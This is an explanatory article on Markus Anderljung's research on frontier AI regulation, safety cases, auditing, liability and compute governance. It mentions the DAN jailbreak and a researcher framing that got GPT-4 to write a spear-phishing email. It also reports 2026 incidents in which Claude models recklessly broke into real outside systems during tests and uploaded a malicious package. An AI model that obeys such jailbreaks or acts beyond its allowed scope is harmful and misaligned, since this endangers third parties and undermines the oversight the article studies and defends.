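# Markus Anderljung on frontier AI regulation, compute governance and EU rule-making

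## Who Markus Anderljung is and why he wants frontier AI regulated

Markus Anderljung researches AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should steer the development of artificial intelligence. He works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. His best-known work, a 2023 paper with 23 co-authors, argues that governments should regulate the most capable AI models while companies are still building them, not only after they are in use.

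He studied the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge. He was executive director of Effektiv Altruism Sweden, according to The Org's *Markus Anderljung*. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung* also lists a post as senior consultant at EY Sweden, part of the professional services firm EY. He later became deputy director of GovAI, which Allan Dafoe had founded in 2018. GovAI began inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on large-scale risks to humanity, and later became independent. His early research included surveys of machine learning researchers about how fast they expected AI to progress, what they thought about its ethics and governance, and which countries they would move to for work.

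For much of 2022 he was on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, where he advised on the British approach to regulating AI. That August he announced a new policy team at GovAI, writing in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (2022) that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years. He led the team as head of policy and then became director of policy and research, which is still his title on an older GovAI profile, *Markus Anderljung*. On GovAI's current staff list, *Team*, he is Principal Researcher and John Halstead is Director of Research. He has also served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

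Anderljung explained why he wants regulation in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Markus Anderljung on how to regulate cutting-edge AI models*. He expects AI to be among the most important technologies humanity has ever developed, and he thinks that if competition alone decides what companies build and release, the result will be "far from optimal". He suggested that competition between states did some good in the industrial era, when a state that wanted to keep up probably had to educate its people and give women the vote. He doubts that AI works the same way, though he said that "to some extent we don't know". Competition in AI seems to him to reward building new systems fast, before anyone knows quite what they will do, and then handing more and more tasks over to them.

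### What counts as frontier AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model on a large and varied body of data, usually by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The developer or its customers can then adapt this single model to a wide range of tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training runs of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, come up throughout this field.

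Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, applied the term frontier AI to foundation models that are highly capable and "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". By this they meant significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through accident or misuse. They gave four examples of such capabilities:

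- letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation with hardly any instruction;
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power;
- escaping human control by deception.

The word "could" matters in this definition because many of the precautions that Anderljung and his co-authors wanted have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. The definition therefore had to cover models not yet known to be dangerous. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify, and suggested very high training compute as a rough first test for identifying them. In a footnote, they suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than any developer had used by then. They excluded narrow systems, such as one built only to find toxic molecules, even where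 these are dangerous, because the people who build them intend or at least foresee the harm and can be dealt with through more targeted law.

They admitted that the definition was too imprecise to write into law. A regulator would have to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it, yet the rules exist largely to force that judgement. Partly for this reason, some of the co-authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty, as development that pushes beyond existing capabilities. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems", wording taken with small changes from the governments' AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

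The 2024 definition is easier to apply, but it no longer mentions danger. Some system always counts as frontier AI, however harmless it is, and a dangerous model stops counting once other models overtake it, even though it is just as dangerous as before. The two definitions cover roughly the same models only while the newest models are also the dangerous ones.

Legislators have mostly resorted to defining frontier models by training compute. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois now use the same language. The EU presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much, but lets a developer rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Maldonado objects that a threshold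 meant for a handful of systems will soon cover many more. Grok 3 was the first model to cross 10^26, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed threshold and defines the frontier by capability alone, which brings back the 2023 difficulty of having to measure capability first.

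### The argument of the 2023 paper

Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Foundation models may gain capabilities that threaten public safety severely.
2. Such capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may fail to notice them, even after release.
3. Nobody can yet reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, whether through misuse or by accident.
4. Capabilities spread quickly once one developer has them.

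Therefore regulation has to reach the development and release of these models as well as their use.

The claim about unexpected capabilities depends on developers being better at predicting a model's loss than the particular skills they care about. Loss, roughly the model's error rate on its training task, tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills do not always improve as smoothly. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Anderljung gave the example of ever larger models that do very badly at multiplying three-digit numbers until, quite suddenly, one gets it right. The usual guess is that the smaller models approximate the answer, and that at some point in training a model learns how to actually calculate it.

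Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. Some sceptics argue that the jumps look sudden because of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for getting four digits out of five right. They may well be right about the measurement, but this weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because many dangerous tasks, such as following a recipe for a pathogen, fail if a single step is wrong.

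The premise also rests on the fact that users go on finding new abilities in a model long after its release. For example, it took people a while to discover that language models solve many more problems when asked to reason step by step. Fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) can also add abilities, as can connecting a model to a calculator, a search engine or other software. So a developer who tests a model thoroughly on release day has tested something less capable than what people will be using a year later. No one can test exhaustively either, because there are so many tasks a foundation model might turn out to be good at.

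In 2023, the evidence on misuse was mostly about "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. One that Anderljung described to 80,000 Hours told ChatGPT that it was now DAN, for "Do Anything Now", and no longer had to follow its maker's rules. Developers patch such tricks and users invent new ones. Anderljung drew more from a subtler case, in which a GovAI colleague asked GPT-4 to write a spear-phishing email, a message designed to get a particular person, in this case a politician, to click on a link. The colleague truthfully told the model that he was a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks, and it complied. A criminal could type the same words, and better training against jailbreaks would not solve this problem, because whether the request is harmful depends on facts outside the conversation.

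The premises reinforce one another. Suppose a developer releases a model with safeguards, and users then discover a dangerous ability that its tests had missed. If the model has already spread through publication, imitation or theft, nobody can take it back. Rules about use come too late in such a case, and they don't reach the people most likely to do harm. A regulator can tell hospitals and power companies how to use AI because it knows where to find them, but criminals and hostile governments will not comply. Anderljung and his co-authors concluded that a regulator must be able to act on the developer during training, at release and afterwards, and they proposed safety standards, reporting duties and means of enforcement to make this possible.

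Anderljung explained the purpose of regulation to 80,000 Hours by comparing society to a group crossing a minefield, with frontier developers walking in front. The regulator wants them to find the mines before stepping on them. Whoever finds a mine must plant a flag, "not on the mine, but maybe next to it", to warn everyone behind. In practice, if a certain way of training a model turned out to produce, say, help with biological weapons, the rules would forbid others to build that kind of model. He did not expect such bans to hold forever, because some people will build in secret and computing gets cheaper every year. Society must therefore also disarm the mines, by learning to defend itself against capabilities it cannot contain.

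Anderljung said that whether this regulation looks heavy-handed depends on what AI is compared with. It is a lot by the standards of ordinary software but routine for a new aeroplane or power plant, and he thinks releasing a frontier AI system is a bigger decision than introducing either of those.

### Criticism of the word and of the evidence

Before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the British government had let industry set the agenda. He said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), however, traced the term to 2018, when it appeared, often in Chinese news sources, as a neutral name for advanced research. But Stilgoe had a point about who gave it its present meaning. The first proper definition that the AI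 risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the 2023 paper, several of whose authors worked at OpenAI. Within about two months, the British government was describing its new Frontier AI Taskforce in words that match GovAI's summary of that paper.

Others object to the "frontier" metaphor. Gina Helfrich called for dropping the term in *The harms of terminology* (2024), and Schuett and colleagues noted her criticism in a footnote but kept the word. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a historical case against it in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security. They argue that in American history, talk of a frontier gave people permission to take what they wanted and leave others to suffer the consequences. They see the same pattern in AI companies that train models on copyrighted work without settled legal grounds, and in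 OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers, paid little more than a dollar an hour, to sort through descriptions of violence and abuse.

None of this refutes a premise of Anderljung's argument, and calling the same models "high-risk foundation models" wouldn't change the argument. He uses "frontier" to mark out who should have extra duties, which is nearly the reverse of a licence to grab. But the criticism does apply to the minefield comparison, in which society is already walking behind the companies and the only question is how to avoid the mines. Schneier and Sanders also want people to ask whether to cross this field and who decided that these companies should lead, and the comparison leaves those questions out.

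The complaint that the risks are imaginary challenges the first premise, and in 2023 it had some merit. Anderljung and his co-authors presented the premise as a forecast, and wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have the capabilities they feared. Their most striking evidence on chemical weapons was a drug-discovery system that came up with more than 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules, but their definition excludes narrow systems like that one. They also cited a more relevant experiment, in which a language model with access to a remote-controlled laboratory was in some cases willing to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. They claimed only that it would be "rash to dismiss the possibility" of deception by AI systems.

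Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, said at the time that there was no existential threat from AI "or any evidence for one", and that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from biased systems already used in policing and job interviews. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* made a similar case, citing, among other examples, wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. The first objection doesn't fully apply to the 2023 paper, whose authors set the bar at severe harm to public safety, far short of extinction. The objection about distraction is harder to answer. They did say that governments should urgently address the harms of existing systems and that frontier regulation was only one part of the job, but legislators have limited time and may not do both.

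### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later events have supported the forecast more than the charge that it was imaginary. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Offensive cyber capability was on the 2023 list. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The episode establishes a dangerous capability, but not the catastrophic harm described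 in the 2023 definition.

GovAI has found that AI models passed capability thresholds in biology years before experts had expected. This partly supports the claim that dangerous capabilities arrive unexpectedly. A government that had waited until the dates experts forecast would have started late. But evaluators tested for the capabilities and found them, just as Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before deciding who should have it. The bad surprises recorded so far have been more about when capabilities arrived than about hidden abilities, though an ability that nobody has found would not be in the record. Passing a threshold on a test also does not show that a novice with a chatbot could make a pathogen in a real laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies in handling materials rather than knowing facts.

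Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

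A human mistake made each incident Anthropic described possible, and the models were doing what their testers had asked, only to the wrong targets. No outsider misused a released product, which is the problem the 2023 jailbreaks illustrated. These facts limit what can be concluded, but the incidents do support the broader claim that developers cannot reliably control what their models do. They also support the paper's conclusion more directly than any example available in 2023, because the models did this during testing, which a law covering only customers' use of AI would not have reached.

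## The rules he proposes and the charge of regulatory capture

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for a regulatory regime. The first is a standing process for writing and updating safety standards, involving AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives. The second is a set of registration and reporting duties, together with whistleblower protection, that would let a regulator see what developers are building. The third is enforcement, which could be as mild as voluntary certification, or could involve an authority that investigates and fines developers, or a licensing system in which developers need permission before they train or release a model.

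Hardly any standards of this kind existed in 2023, so the paper includes a first draft. It proposes that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders test it, release it only on terms that fit the assessed risk, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company plans to train a larger model than any before it. It first builds small versions to predict what the full model will be able to do, and it reports its plans to the regulator. If the country licenses development, the company must also show that thieves could not easily copy the model's weights (its trained parameters). During the months of training, the company tests saved copies of the model, because a dangerous ability could appear partway through.

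Once training ends, the company and outside experts test which dangerous things the model can do and how reliably it does what people intend. They count an ability as dangerous only if it adds to what people could already do without the model. The result puts the model at one of four levels, for which the paper gives examples:

| Assessed risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
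| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who receives the weights |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Release with identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and strict monitoring |
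| Severe risks that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

Suppose the imaginary model is placed on the third level. The company releases it to customers whose identity it has checked, and repeats a shorter risk assessment about every three months. In the eighth month, users connect the model to laboratory software, and its advice on pathogens improves greatly. The company now has to move the model up a level and withdraw it, which it can do only because the weights never left its servers. If the company ignores the standards, the authority can name it publicly, fine it or, in very bad cases, bar it from the market.

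The paper supports licensing less firmly than its reputation suggests. Anderljung and his co-authors were confident that self-regulation would not be enough and that governments would have to intervene. But they presented licensing as one option, warranted "only" for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively. If the condition were met later, they would start by requiring a licence for wide release. A licence for development "may be a useful complement", since a model can be stolen or used internally before any release. They did not say how much evidence of harm would be enough. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview brings that evidence closer, but it is hard to judge whether other approaches are inadequate in the United States,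 which has barely tried the milder ones.

### What 51 experts agreed on

There is some evidence that specialists liked the content of these standards. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and five colleagues (2023), including Anderljung, asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term referred to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They hand-picked 92 experts, and 51 (55.4%) replied.

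Of those who replied, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of their models, restrict how people use them, and have people attack them to find flaws. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Respondents disagreed most, at 16.2%, with the statement that labs should avoid large jumps in capability. The 2023 paper lists avoiding such jumps as a possible later standard.

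A sample like this can show that a small field has a shared view, but not that the view is right or that anyone outside the field holds it. About half of the respondents worked at the labs. The paper acknowledges that the invitations probably favoured people the researchers knew, and that abstract wording probably raised agreement. People can easily support "third-party audits" when nobody has specified who pays or what the auditor may see. The statements were also about what labs should do, not what governments should force them to do. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment before deployment averaged 1.9, but notifying a state body before deployment averaged 0.9. Among respondents from the labs, notification averaged only 0.5, though the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. So the survey supports the draft standards much better than it supports reporting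 duties, and it doesn't test licensing.

### How a developer would show that a model is safe

Most of Anderljung's later work on these rules is about evidence. Outside testing is one source of it, and Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, gave six conditions for making it worth having, under the acronym ASPIRE:

- **Access:** testers need the model itself, including versions without safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it.
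- **Searching attitude:** they should hunt for unknown problems. Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only during the official test, and a developer could game a fixed test in the same way.
- **Proportionality:** riskier models should get more scrutiny.
- **Independence:** the developer gives up some control over who the testers are, what they are paid, what they examine and whom they tell. Enron's auditors missed a fraud partly because they were too close to its managers.
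- **Resources:** testers need money, computing power and time, which for the leading models of 2023 meant at least six months. A rushed certification contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.
- **Expertise:** no single team knows enough, and on biological weapons the necessary people may work for only a few governments.

Some of these conditions conflict. Each additional tester with deep access increases the risk that a model will leak, so the paper favours letting outsiders work with it through controlled connections.

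Testers can report what a model does, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators in the United States use a numerical limit. The chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered similar limits for AI. A risk threshold caps the likelihood and severity of harm. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards when a model has a specified ability, such as giving useful instructions for a biological weapon.

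An invented example shows how a risk threshold can lead to a capability threshold. Suppose society will accept an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per year of a certain kind of attack. If ten people a year attempt it, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the risk without AI is about 1 in 10,000. A model that doubles each person's chance adds another 1 in 10,000, which just reaches the limit. The capability threshold is therefore a doubling of an attacker's chance of success, which a developer can test for in an experiment. But nobody knows the number of attackers well, and if it is actually 100, the same model adds ten times the permitted risk.

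This is why Koessler and her co-authors would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and would let them inform but not settle decisions about release. They saw an advantage in fixing a limit in advance, because a company that has just spent heavily on a model will be tempted to find whatever risk it poses acceptable. With a fixed limit, though, the company will be tempted to underestimate the risk instead. So far companies have barely taken up the idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are written policies setting out what capabilities or risks would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. None of the 12 expressed the risk it would tolerate as a product of severity and probability. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%, and the best, OpenAI's, was 28%.

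*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which Anderljung co-wrote, borrows the safety case from industries such as nuclear power, where a developer must argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. A case has a scope, an objective, arguments and evidence. In the paper's sketch, the scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account, and the objective is to keep the yearly chance that it causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, outside attacks on the model and forecasts of how much users might improve it. The case expires once the model improves by more than the developer allowed for.

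The sketch is only an illustration, but it shows two difficulties. Its objective is the sort of number that Koessler and colleagues thought nobody could yet estimate reliably, and the argument from inability gets weaker with every generation of models. Anthropic could not have used that argument for Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and would have had to argue that its safeguards or its choice of customers made the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make an adequate case for much more dangerous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks, but argues that work on safety cases pays too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. A case that a developer writes once, to get a release approved, would miss much of what makes the method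 useful elsewhere.

Someone also has to check that the developer is telling the truth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with secure access to confidential information examine whole companies, including their security, decision-making and the models they use only internally. Anderljung is one of 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim. The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice and should be the baseline for frontier developers. At level 2, which the paper recommends soon for the leading companies, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now audits can catch carelessness much more reliably than deliberate deception. The paper also calls for a body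 to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress set up for accounting firms after Enron.

AI now does part of the work of building AI, a problem that tests on a finished model can't reveal. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues, with Anderljung as senior author, proposed 14 metrics to track this. They were especially concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. If AI triples the amount of code a company writes and its staff review twice as much as before, the gap widens even though oversight has increased.

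The metrics include how often a company's monitoring catches an AI that testers have told to sabotage experiments, how many defects slip through in AI-written work, and how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of people. Any one of them can mislead, since spending on computing, for example, might rise just because a company is training bigger models. Chan and colleagues would worry most about combinations, such as AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase. They suggested that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the metrics, including attempts by AI systems to subvert research. This would give specific content to the 2023 paper's reporting duties, which had been vague.

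### Principles, lawsuits and promises

A legislator who accepts all this still has to decide how detailed the law should be. It could say "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or it could prescribe a particular test. Schuett and colleagues, in *From Principles to Rules*, advised starting mostly with principles, watching closely how companies apply them, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. A detailed rule written too early may fix a bad practice in law. But their advice assumes that regulators with limited expertise and access to information are better at judging a company's practices than at writing rules. That is plausible, because judging a practice is easier than designing one, but less so when the company is also the main source of information about what it does.

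The threat of lawsuits from people harmed by AI also gives companies a reason to be careful, without a regulator telling them how. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) considered what such lawsuits could do before and after regulation arrives. The law professor Gabriel Weil read them as giving liability a subsidiary role, as a "gap-filler", and disagreed. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people, and that liability addresses this directly by making developers pay.

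Weil's argument works best for harms that are large enough to justify a lawsuit but that the company can still afford to compensate. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and by then a payment would not undo much of the harm. Anderljung's co-author Ramakrishnan has since gone further, concluding in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability is inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse", which is especially troubling because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company that investigates a danger and records its findings may be creating evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan still expects lawsuits to be the main form of governance for now, because regulation in advance is so weak.

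Companies' own promises are the remaining alternative. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anderljung has treated such policies as a useful start, but a brief he co-wrote gives a reason not to rely on them alone. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had begun to measure a model's risk against what competitors' models already make possible. Their frameworks let them weaken safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's summary of the brief.

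Each company is right that strict safeguards on its own model achieve little if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But when several companies reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. A law can stop this by binding that company too, provided it falls within the law's jurisdiction.

### The charge of capture

Critics attacked the 2023 paper on several grounds. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the paper and replied that month with an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, but not the development of models. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. If regulators demanded that guarantee, he warned, the public would get only restricted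 products, while a few companies and governments would keep the full models and the power that comes with them.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a related case against licensing a month before the paper appeared. They thought licensing would fail because falling training costs let more people build capable models, and that in the meantime it would leave the market to a few companies. In a later essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email can look just like ordinary marketing, so they would rely on defences outside the model, such as email filters.

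The paper by Anderljung and colleagues has 24 authors, eight of whom list an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere. A ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at these companies, but the two corresponding authors, Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek, were not. OpenAI posted the paper on its website as a publication. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Licensing costs that would barely affect OpenAI could put a start-up out of business, so it is reasonable to suspect that the industry was designing rules to protect itself.

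Anderljung and colleagues listed regulatory capture, concentration of power and abuse by governments among the dangers of their own proposal. They suggested involving many interest groups in rule-making, relying on independent expertise, making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, helping smaller companies with compliance costs, and acting against abuses of market dominance.

The reply to Howard is fairly good on misuse. Criminals ignore rules on use, and the four risk levels don't require a guarantee of harmlessness, since a model with dangerous abilities can still go on sale with safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to answer, because Anderljung accepts their main fact, that a model can't distinguish a researcher from a criminal. His own phishing example showed this. He concludes that developers should find out who their customers are, while they conclude that society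 should strengthen its defences. Both can be right for different harms. Email filters and checks on DNA orders (which the 2023 paper also recommended) can stop some attacks whatever model the attacker used. Rules for developers matter most where no such defence exists, or where a model does damage before anyone outside the company has used it, as in the security tests of 2026.

The reply on concentration is much weaker. It relies on subsidies and competition policy that other parts of government would have to supply, and a licence does make it harder to enter the market. The authors' employers are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. OpenAI's later conduct also fits poorly with a simple story of capture. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Capture seems a greater concern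 in the design that Anderljung and his co-authors came to prefer. Buhl and colleagues conceded that reviewing safety cases takes subjective judgement, which leaves more room for undue favours, and that regulators who no longer write the rules may never build up expertise. They added that a rule-making process may be easier to lobby, so detailed rules don't guarantee protection either.

Opponents also say that regulation would hand the lead to China. The 2023 paper addresses a related worry, that developers will move abroad to escape the rules. It proposes applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever the developer built it, because companies won't give up a large market. That would cover a Chinese company with American customers but not a Chinese laboratory working for its own government. Against the objection about China, the most useful part of the scheme is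 security, since a lead is worth little if a rival state can steal the weights. This meets the objection only in part, because testing takes time and nothing in the scheme makes a rival spend the same time on it.

### How much of this is now US law

The United States has adopted parts of the reporting scheme and almost nothing else. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

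California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its own framework. But each company decides what its framework promises, and the law sets no standard for those promises. It also doesn't require a licence or an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble the Californian law, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them.

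Proposals in Congress go much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that had not become law by 4 December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, the release licence that the 2023 paper held in reserve. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, a stricter version of the idea that drew the most disagreement in the 2023 survey of experts.

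## Computing power as a regulatory tool, and what to do when capabilities spread

To apply rules like these, a regulator has to identify the developers they cover, including any that don't come forward, preferably before training ends. Anderljung and many of his colleagues think the best place to look is the hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues made a detailed case for compute governance, the use of control or knowledge of AI chips and data centres to pursue policy goals. Anderljung was one of eight primary authors among the 19, who disagreed considerably about which of the policies they described would be wise.

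Developers build AI from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identified four properties that make them easier to govern.

AI chips are detectable, because a cluster for training a leading model contains tens of thousands of them and can draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and work out how many operations they can perform. They also come from a very concentrated supply chain. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using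 machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared this with nuclear technology. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what its owner runs there, and most large data centres do ordinary computing.

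### What governments could do with this

The paper describes three uses, the first of which is visibility. Chipmakers could give every advanced chip an identifier, and sellers could report each transfer to an international registry, so that a regulator would know who had enough chips for a frontier training run. More recently, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing work, so that outsiders could check whether a company that had promised to slow down had moved chips from research to serving customers. In their illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

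The second use is allocation, which means steering compute towards some people and projects and away from others. Governments do this when they give academics subsidised computing time, and when they ban chip exports to a rival. A much more drastic version is a "compute reserve", which would buy most of the leading chips and release them faster or slower, somewhat as a central bank manages the money supply.

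The third use is enforcement. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and stop working if the licence expires. Sastry and colleagues called mechanisms of this kind "highly speculative". They would need security technology that nobody has shown to work against a hostile owner, whereas reporting needs little more than a law and some forms.

They also discussed the risks at length. People use computers for almost everything, so monitoring computation can expose private lives and trade secrets, and a government file on every frontier training run would be an obvious target for spies. Restrictions on chips could slow economic growth, especially if a threshold that covers a few very large companies today comes to cover much of the industry. If officials can switch off other people's chips, a corrupt government could abuse that power and a hacker could steal it.

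Their main protection is to keep the controls narrow. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a regulator could leave phones and gaming computers alone. They would also use controls only against harms too large to compensate afterwards, and would review the controls at least once a year. However, this narrowness depends on current technology and would disappear if developers learned to train leading models on ordinary hardware scattered across many places.

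### A threshold worked out

The part of compute governance that legislators have taken up most is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For each token of text, a typical language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust itself. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, this gives:

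6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is a fifth above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about an eighth of the 10^26 used in American rules. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training this model on ten thousand of them would take a little over six weeks at full speed, or about five months at a more realistic 30%.

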